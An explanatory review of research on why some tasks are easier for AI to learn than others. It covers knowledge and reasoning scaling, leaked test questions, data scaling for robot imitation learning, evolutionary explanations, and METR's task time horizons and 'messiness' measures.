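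Models can learn to recognise when they don't know an answer without learning more facts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to estimate its confidence in its answers by training only on mathematics problems. It got very few answers right on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but its confidence predicted whether it was right about as well as the confidence of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Companies could therefore make models more reliable on tasks that need many facts without making them much larger.

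### Knowledge and reasoning improve in different ways

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a question difficult for a model. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Five scales covered knowledge, such as natural science and everyday customs, and others covered abilities such as logical reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of a group of five people.

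The researchers then tested 15 models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it would get half the questions right. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, which they estimated using only questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science.

Models did worse on questions that required more knowledge, just as they did on questions that required more reasoning. This is compatible with Davidson's claim, which was about comparative advantage. A question about an obscure enzyme is harder for a model than one about water, but it may be even harder for a person. Zhou and colleagues did not give people the same questions, so we cannot tell from their results whether needing more knowledge favours AI.

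The results show that knowledge and reasoning improve for different reasons. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning scores rose in models trained to work through problems step by step, even small ones. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from the output of a larger reasoning model got 74.8% of all the questions right, compared with 68.3% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which had no such training. Llama still tended to do better on knowledge.

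Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so they can have many parameters without needing much more computation. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model with as many parameters, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. In Li's tests, the total number of parameters also predicted knowledge better than the number in use.

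The best way to use a fixed amount of training compute may therefore depend on the task. A developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) describes a method for finding the best balance separately for factual questions and for code, and its authors suspected the two balances would differ. If a model's knowledge is limited mainly by how much it can store, the larger model should do better on factual questions.

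### Comparisons with human experts

Testing for a comparative advantage requires scores for people as well as models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, combines scores from many benchmarks and includes several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The best models scored higher than every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they probably scored higher than average adults but lower than experts.

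The table shows the three scientific tests for which the analysis gives separate scores. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows the best model's lead over the experts as a share of the gap between the experts' score and a perfect score.

| Test | Experts in the field | Best model | Share of the remaining distance |
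|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Chemistry | 43.3% | 80.9% | 66% |
| WMDP Biology | 60.5% | 87.5% | 68% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 94.6% | 71% |

The models' lead looks much bigger in chemistry than on GPQA Diamond largely because experts scored higher on GPQA, which left less room for improvement. The policy lab attributes the leads mainly to breadth of recall. A chemist with a doctorate knows one part of chemistry very well, but the test covers many. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could do that chemist's research.

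The contrast with abstract puzzles supports Davidson's claim, since the puzzles need few facts and experts still do better on them. But the evidence is thin. The analysis had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, and it needed extra assumptions to produce a single answer. The group of scientific tests also includes FrontierMath, which needs a lot of reasoning.

BrainBench compares models with specialists on a task closer to research. Each question presents two versions of a recent neuroscience abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and the test-taker has to pick the real one. The researchers counted the version whose text a model predicted better as its choice. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models did better than neuroscientists, and that extra training on neuroscience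 papers improved a model further.

Models probably aren't just recalling individual facts when they do well at BrainBench, because the real findings were new. They may have learned from thousands of papers which kinds of result usually follow from which kinds of experiment, which helps even when none of the papers contains the answer. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well at BrainBench, so models don't seem to need to read a paper as a person would.

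### Leaked test questions

High exam scores could also result from the exam being in the model's training data. Test questions often end up on the web, and a model trained on the answers will look more knowledgeable than it is.

A model's size limits how much it can memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. A typical token carries about 3 bits, so the model cannot have memorised most of its training data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough deduplicated text, the models could reproduce passages from it no more often than passages that were not in the training data.

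Many websites may copy the questions from popular benchmarks, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that a model will remember such questions much better than a page it saw once. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a model has seen a given passage. The standard test measures how much probability the model assigns to the text, and Morris and colleagues predict that for most modern models it does no better than chance on an average passage.

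Researchers can separate useful knowledge from leaked answers in several ways, the simplest of which is to write new questions. Li generated many of his questions from databases of institutions and researchers, so a model could not have learned those from an old exam. BrainBench used recent findings, although a model might have been trained on early versions of some of the papers.

Another check is to ask a model to use a fact in a new way. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single fixed biography of each person. The models could repeat the biographies word for word but could answer almost no questions about them, even after further training on how to answer such questions. Models that had seen the same facts in many wordings could answer the questions. A model that has only memorised the answer to an exam question should similarly fail when asked to compare two birth dates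 or apply a rule to a new case.

Zhou and colleagues rated how likely each question was to have appeared in books, on websites or in earlier tests. This lets researchers compare unusual questions with common ones that need similar knowledge. If a model does well only on the common ones, it may be because the answers leaked, or because common questions tend to be about facts that many documents repeat.

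### Looking facts up

Search tools could make memory much less important. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as did people who were given the text. A simple keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, although it was slightly worse at finding the right text for rare facts. The models were small by current standards.

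*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train models that remember less and rely instead on the evidence they receive. When these models could decline to answer, the share of their answers that were correct was on average 17.4 percentage points higher than for ordinary models. They were also better at recognising incomplete or misleading evidence. For tasks where the relevant documents are available, careful reading may therefore matter more than remembering many facts.

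Search helps people too, so it should reduce the advantage AI gets from memory, but it will not eliminate it. If a report needs 50 facts and a person takes two minutes to find each one, the search takes 100 minutes, while a model can recall the common ones at once and look up the rest quickly. People also have to know what to search for. A lawyer who has never heard of a local rule about tenants' deposits has no reason to look for it when drafting a lease. A model that has read about the rule many times may include it without being asked, though it may also invent a rule that doesn't exist.

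The advantage is smallest when the facts are not public. A model cannot have memorised which of a firm's customers pay late or why an engineer built a machine in an unusual way. Like a new employee, it can look these facts up if somebody wrote them down. Otherwise, it will lack information that someone who has worked at the firm for ten years will know.

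## Evidence on human demonstrations, from robots to games

Much of what people know about their work is never written down, especially physical skills. A cook can write down a recipe, but not how each finger moves while peeling a potato. To imitate the cook, a model needs a record that pairs what the cook saw at each moment with what they did next.

Text is already a record of its writer's actions. Someone writing an email chooses one word after another, and the finished email preserves those choices in order. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, attributes much of the recent advance in AI to the vast amount of training data available, with the largest models now learning from tens of trillions of tokens. Hardly anyone wrote that text to teach a machine, so AI companies got a record of much office work by accident.

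Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that a spreadsheet shows an analyst's finished financial model but not the steps taken to build it. A signed contract likewise leaves out the clauses the lawyers tried and rejected. Still, the text of the contract is most of what the lawyers had to produce, whereas a folded shirt has no trace of the hand movements that folded it.

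Robotics researchers therefore have to make their own records. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer logs the position of every joint. A cheaper method is to give people a handheld gripper with a camera attached, so they can record the same movements without a robot.

### Variety and repetition

Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes used such grippers to find out how many demonstrations a robot needs. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 tests on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. The researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, and trained models on various subsets of the data. They scored each model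 from 0 to 1 in eight new places with new objects.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − score ≈ β × N^α

N is the number of places, β is a constant and α is negative. The researchers predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 places to reach a score of 0.99. The score with 32 places was 0.933, so they were predicting that 37 times as many places would cut the shortfall to about a seventh. That implies an α of roughly −0.5, so halving the shortfall would take nearly four times as many places. The fit has only six data points, and the researchers did not test the prediction.

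Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and four objects in each, scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations in total, although the researchers had over 6,400. They recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations per place, in as many places as possible. Four people following this advice collected enough data for two new tasks in one afternoon. The robots then successfully folded towels 87.5% of the time and unplugged chargers 90% of the time in places they had never seen.

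These tasks were easy, each had a separate model, and the towel needed only one fold. About 1,800 demonstrations were enough to teach a robot to pour water, but only because the part of the model that processes images had already been trained on a large collection of pictures. When the researchers trained that part from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

### From thousands of hours to a million

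Companies have since trained general-purpose robot models on much larger collections, mostly recordings of people. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated hand positions, and the model learned to predict how the wrists and fingers would move.

The researchers, led by a team at the chip company NVIDIA, trained five versions on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They then gave each version up to 100 robot demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting hand movements fell along a line:

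L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

L is the average squared error. The paper gives D as the number of hours, but that can't be right, because the error would be negative above about 3,000 hours. If D is in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, dropping by 0.002 with each doubling. The line fits the five points almost perfectly (R² = 0.9983), but it would reach zero error at around 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then. Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate it. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, also raises the question of how much of the gain depends on using a robot hand so similar to a human one.

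In a further experiment, the researchers added a stage of training on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of similar tabletop tasks. The robot then learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and it succeeded 88% of the time. Versions trained without the large video collection or without the extra stage failed.

Generalist, a robotics company, reports the highest success rates. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes training on 270,000 hours of recordings. Prediction error L followed a power law in the amount of data D, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D_c and α are constants, so each doubling of the data reduced the error by the same proportion. Like the Tsinghua team, the company found that variety and quality mattered more than volume.

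Generalist trained its next model on half a million hours of data recorded by devices that people wore. *GEN-1*, from April 2026, compares success rates on three tasks.

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

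The first two columns of results give better evidence for the value of recordings, because the model design is the same in both. GEN-1 had more data, but it also used reinforcement learning and several new methods, so any of these could explain the last 35 points. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

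*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that the electronics company Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers. As the amount of data increased, success in unfamiliar places rose from about 25% to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. Making the model larger helped much less. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives results for four further tasks, including loading laundry. With under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, the model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for an existing model, π0.5. With about 40 hours, the figures were 85% and 53%. Yet on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, the model succeeded at only 13.93% of tasks, which was the best result of any model compared.

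The largest collection belongs to Dyna Robotics (2026), which announced in August that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video. The newsletter topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, gives the company's overall scores on 14 tasks after some further training on robots: 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. On average, a tenfold increase in video raised the score by about 11 percentage points.

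Performance on individual tasks improved less smoothly. The robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox when trained on 100,000 hours of video or less, but with a million hours it succeeded 90% of the time. A forecaster who extrapolated the average score would not have known when the robot would become able to do this task.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that robots are very far from having as much data as chatbots. He wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperation data reported by then amounted to about one year. At that rate, he said, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be available in 100,000 years.

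The calculation assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a chatbot, which nobody has shown. An hour of video also contains different information from an hour of reading. The rate of collection changed too, as the larger datasets show.

| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording | How many times larger 100,000 years is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in Goldberg's estimate | About 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 |
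| EgoScale | 20,854 | 2.4 | 42,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |

If recordings of people count, the data gap fell by a factor of over 100 within a year. Goldberg's definition requires video together with robot motor commands, and these recordings lack the commands. By that standard, progress has been slower but still fast. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected over 100,000 hours of robot data in a single year.

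Goldberg also doubted that ordinary video would help much, because software cannot recover precise finger movements from flat images. EgoScale is evidence against this, since its robots improved as the researchers added more video, even though the estimates of hand positions were noisy. But that video came from head-mounted cameras, and 829 hours of it had accurate hand tracking, so the 35,000 years of video on YouTube would be harder to use.

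According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and NVIDIA, are among those who expect humanoid robots to do factory work or surgery within a few years. Generalist goes further, claiming that robotics is "no longer limited by data". In November 2025 it was adding 10,000 hours of recordings a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 1,700 years, so its claim can be true only if robots need far less data than chatbots do.

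All of these people have a commercial interest in the answer, including Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi Robotics, a maker of parcel-sorting robots. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so the dispute is about timing. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at a narrow job and letting them record data while they work. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years this way. This is an example of data as a by-product of work, as in Farboodi and colleagues' model, although the Tsinghua results suggest that a robot will learn less from sorting millions of parcels in similar warehouses than from working the same number of hours in different places.

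### Evolution as a rival explanation

Scarce data may not be the main reason robots lag behind. Erdil's essay on Moravec's paradox develops Moravec's own explanation, that the skills evolution has refined for longest are the hardest to reproduce. A skill must also have mattered for survival, since otherwise there would have been little selection pressure to improve it.

The human genome is too small to store the skills themselves. Erdil estimates that it contains about 400 megabytes of information, while the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. Genes can specify only the brain's general layout, some instincts and how it learns. He therefore thinks evolution gave people very good algorithms for learning to see and move. Leading AI systems already train on more data than a person encounters and use at least as much computation,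 so where people still do better, they must have better algorithms.

This leads to a prediction that does not involve data. If ordinary people are nearly as good at a task as the best people with the same amount of training, evolution has probably refined the ability heavily, and AI will automate the task late. Erdil expects plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to keep their jobs longer than software engineers. A reader objected that physical skill also varies enormously, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained.

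DYNA-2 provides some support for Erdil's view. Dyna Robotics equates the model's million hours of training video with 170 years of waking life, about ten times what a 17-year-old has had. A 17-year-old can easily turn a key, but the model scored only 53% across its 14 tasks. People evidently learn more from each hour. The comparison puts the algorithm at a disadvantage, though, because video doesn't convey touch and the robots' hands differed from those of the people they were copying.

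The two explanations are compatible, because how much data a learner needs depends on its algorithm, but they suggest different remedies. If data is scarce, more recordings should make robots better, as happened in all four of the large experiments. Erdil's account suggests that a better learning algorithm would bring the same improvement with much less data.

### AlphaGo Zero and the first reward

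Some systems have needed no human examples. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from records of games between strong human players. In 2017, DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, from the rules alone. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won by 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

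DeepMind also trained a network similar to the self-taught AlphaGo Zero on human games for comparison. This network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

A program can learn Go without human demonstrations because the game itself provides everything they would have. A computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation, and the rules determine who won. In self-play, one side wins every game, so there is always a reward to learn from, even when both sides play at random. The player's opponent improves along with it, which keeps its success rate near 50%, the rate at which a pass-or-fail score provides the most information.

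A robot that moves its arms at random will almost never fold a shirt. If it succeeded once in a million attempts and each attempt took a minute, it would need almost two years of continuous practice, on average, to earn its first reward. If imitating people raised its success rate to one in ten, it would earn a reward about every ten minutes and could then keep improving by trial and error.

Demonstrations are therefore necessary when a model starting without them would earn no reward in the attempts the developer can run, and no other method would get it to earn any. A curriculum or partial credit can sometimes do this, and Motwani and colleagues found that a curriculum worked for chains of arithmetic problems. Once rewards are frequent enough, more demonstrations may save time but are not essential, and reinforcement learning can then make the model better than the people it copied. When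 nobody can score the attempts, as with most contracts, the model still has to learn mainly from demonstrations.

How many attempts a developer can run depends largely on whether a simulator exists. According to Goldberg, simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Friction and tiny changes in a surface's shape are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to overcome this and follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation.

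Robots learned to walk more easily than they learned to handle objects, which fits poorly with Erdil's account. Animals walked long before any of them had skilful hands, so evolution has had longer to refine walking. The availability of a good simulator explains the difference better than evolutionary age does.

### Recording and simulating office work

Companies are now paying for data on the parts of office work that text leaves out. OpenAI's "Project Mercury" has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, according to Forethought. Scale AI, which once relied on large crowds of casual workers, has moved towards experts with professional credentials.

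Other companies record people doing their normal jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a news report by Paul and Horwitz (2026) that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents. Such recordings show the false starts and corrections that a finished document leaves out, but not the employee's reasons or whether their decisions were good.

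Simulated workplaces let a model learn through practice instead of from human examples. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, citing 2025 reporting by Roose, describe virtual computers with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser, in which a model can attempt a whole white-collar job. The startup Mechanize builds training environments from real software systems. A model can learn an office task in such an environment, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by practising under its rules, provided that the environment's score rewards good work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate tasks that need a body at zero for this kind of training because physical work cannot be reduced to software in this way.

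Recordings of the process could be very useful, since KLong gained far more from imitating such records than from its own attempts to reproduce research papers. But those records came from another AI model, which could produce thousands of them cheaply. Employers own most recordings of human office work, and companies that sell AI to businesses commonly promise not to train on their customers' data.

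### Learning from fewer examples

All these efforts are based on the assumption that AI will keep needing many more examples than people do. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this may change quickly if AI becomes able to do AI research and rapidly improves its own software. Such AI could design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does to learn a job.

Collecting enough data would then be easy. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of this burst of software progress. Jobs that only one person does would take longer, because AI would have to shadow that person.

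Forethought argues that an algorithm developed on computer tasks could also work on physical ones, because learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, used one algorithm to learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. The transformer, the network design behind language models, also works for images, sound and robot control. People likewise learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting.

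People show that learning from few examples is possible. They are weaker evidence that one algorithm will be equally efficient at everything, because according to Erdil the brain has several algorithms, and evolution refined the ones for movement most. An algorithm that AI developed mainly on code and mathematics could match people at accounting and still need far more practice to handle a syringe. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn several board games but needed millions of matches for each, which shows that an algorithm can transfer without being sample-efficient.

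The argument is also little help in predicting the order in which AI will automate tasks before AI research is automated. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because few records show good research judgement. It is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved so far. Many companies may refuse to share their data, although Forethought expects most to agree if the resulting AI works only for them.

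A weaker form of the argument already has some support, as the amount of data needed for each new task is falling. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data, and EgoScale's robot learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration. So far, developers have achieved these reductions by first collecting an enormous number of other recordings.

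## Benchmark comparisons across kinds of task

A training experiment can change one feature of a task while holding the others fixed, but only for a few small tasks. Benchmarks cover hundreds of tasks, including some that take a skilled person days. Their results show the order in which AI became able to do different kinds of work, and any explanation of that order has to be consistent with them.

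The features that may make a task easy to automate often occur together, as they do in programming. Comparing benchmarks helps only where tasks have some of these features but not others, and such tasks are less common than one would like.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 170 tasks and found that the models mostly succeeded at the same ones, with an average correlation of about 0.73. The correlation would be much lower if each model had its own arbitrary strengths, so there is a pattern to explain. The two companies probably train on similar material, though, which could account for some of the agreement.

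### METR's measure and its latest readings

That study introduced METR's time horizon. Its easiest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts became the task's length. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results:

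Odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h/t))

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. On METR's tasks β averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks.

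GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes at the end of 2024. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little was left to set an upper limit on its horizon. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

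In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's new tasks include some that are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The week-long figure could easily change because it rests on tasks that METR has only just begun to use.

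Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have had close to a 50% chance of success on each task. With six attempts per task, METR's usual number, it would then have always succeeded or always failed on only about 3% of tasks, rather than the two-thirds METR saw.

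### Long tasks and short training episodes

The rise in time horizons is good evidence against the strictest version of the training-horizon claim, which holds that a developer has to train a model on long tasks for it to be able to do them. Training episodes are mostly short, so if that version were true, we would not expect week-long horizons yet.

METR's benchmark is much weaker evidence against the claim that slow feedback delays automation. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score every task in METR's original suite. Even long tasks of this kind cannot measure how well models do when feedback is slow. But the benchmark measures progress on well-specified software work quite well, and that is a large category, so Witkin goes too far in arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from it.

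The training episodes may also be less short than they look, because the time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent working at five times human speed would need eight hours for a task that takes a person 40, not far beyond the six-hour limit Liu and colleagues used to train KLong.

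Companies may have trained on similar tasks too. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time, and that most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine learning engineering. OpenAI has said that it works on both. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes lengthen the horizon considerably. The long tasks differ from the short ones in subject and in how much attention companies give them, as well as in length.

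Kwa and colleagues thought the faster growth since 2024 could be a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. On that basis, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. It estimated that growth had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold. The November figures show no sign of a slowdown, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still almost exactly tenfold a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

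### How horizons differ between domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks. Many had no record of how long people took, so METR often estimated the times, and the resulting figures are rough. They also date from 2025, so the differences between domains are more useful than the time horizons themselves.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
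|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through a browser or screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Length barely predicts success | – |

Computer use is the most informative comparison because the tasks are short and a program can check most of them, so neither slow feedback nor difficulty of checking explains AI's weaker results. On OSWorld, a test of simple jobs on an ordinary computer, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the best system scored 42.5%, at a time when leading models completed hour-long programming tasks half the time.

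Unfamiliarity might explain why models have short horizons on computer-use tasks, since clicking on the right part of a screen is very different from predicting text. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR found a similarly short horizon on WebArena, where models can read the underlying text of a web page instead of looking at an image, so difficulty with images and clicking cannot be the whole reason. A shortage of demonstrations may also contribute, because few people have recorded themselves using a computer, and the benchmarks cannot separate this effect from that of unfamiliarity.

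A fifty-fold difference amounts to fewer than six doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. METR accordingly described computer use as two years behind rather than improving more slowly. Epoch AI expected OSWorld scores to pass 85% within the year. A feature that delays automation by two years affects the order in which tasks are automated but hardly affects whether AI eventually does them.

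Driving fits this pattern less well. Progress was several times slower than in the other domains, even though every car with cameras and a human driver produces demonstrations and a passenger notices a bad turn at once. Cotra's point about rare but important events could explain the slow progress, but so could driving's need for very high reliability, and either would produce the same trend.

Time horizons can be absurdly long in some domains. Epoch AI cites Tamay Besiroglu's point that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s. The conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative, but the example is useful. Those programs were not trained on human text and could not do other kinds of work. They played well because the rules of chess let a computer search through possible moves and recognise a win.

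### How steeply success falls with length

The value of β also differs between domains, and it affects how automation would unfold. If success falls steeply with task length, AI masters tasks roughly in order of length, and its success rate on each task rises quickly from near zero to near 100%. If success falls gently, AI improves slowly at short and long tasks together, and length is a weak predictor of which tasks it masters first.

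The table applies METR's formula to three values of β and assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months. METR considers a time horizon meaningless if β is below the lowest value. The middle value is METR's average for software tasks, and the highest is an invented example of a steep decline.

| β | Success at one-eighth of the horizon | Success at eight times the horizon | Time for a task to go from 20% to 80% success |
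|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68% | 32% | 44 months |
| 0.6 | 86% | 14% | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 97% | 3% | 9 months |

METR found that success rates fell steeply with task length on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but very gently on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, videos would have to last over 1,000 minutes before the model's score fell below 50%. METR suspects that longer programming problems usually take more steps to solve, while questions about longer videos do not. This fits the experiments on chained arithmetic, where each extra problem was another chance to fail.

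Price predicts a model's success no better than video length does. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to what the client had paid. This surprised METR because the jobs closely resemble those in other software benchmarks.

Data from real work suggests that success declines fairly gently as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the length thus halved the odds of success in March and divided them by 1.6 in October, so β fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5.

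The kind of work made a much larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the software that runs finished models for users. The odds of success are about 11 times as high at 79% as at 25%. With October's slope, a task would have to become roughly 40 times as long for the odds to fall that much. This comparison is crude because monitoring tasks may be shorter, but length is clearly not the main difference between these kinds of work.

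### Messy tasks and missing context

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure some of the differences between tasks that length does not capture. They gave each of their longer tasks one point for each of 16 signs of "messiness" it showed. For example, a task earned a point if it came from real life without simplification, if it limited how often the model could use some resource, or if a mistake could not be undone. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

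The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The linear trend cannot continue through that range, because it would predict a success rate below zero, so nobody knows how much worse models do on work that messy. The researchers also chose factors they expected to be difficult for 2025 models, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness. Even so, messiness explained only a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain.

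Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, but the gap did not widen, as was also the case with computer use. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

The messiness score combines several features that matter here, including unclear feedback, checks that use a lot of resources, and novelty. About 100 tasks are too few to estimate 16 separate effects. The closest to a clean example is a pair of tasks in which the model had to guess a hidden mathematical function but could test only a few guesses. These were among the hardest tasks for their length. They show that models work badly without feedback during an attempt, but they do not show the effect of slow feedback in training. A model could have trained on millions of such puzzles, each scored instantly, and still have to solve the next one with only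 a few tests.

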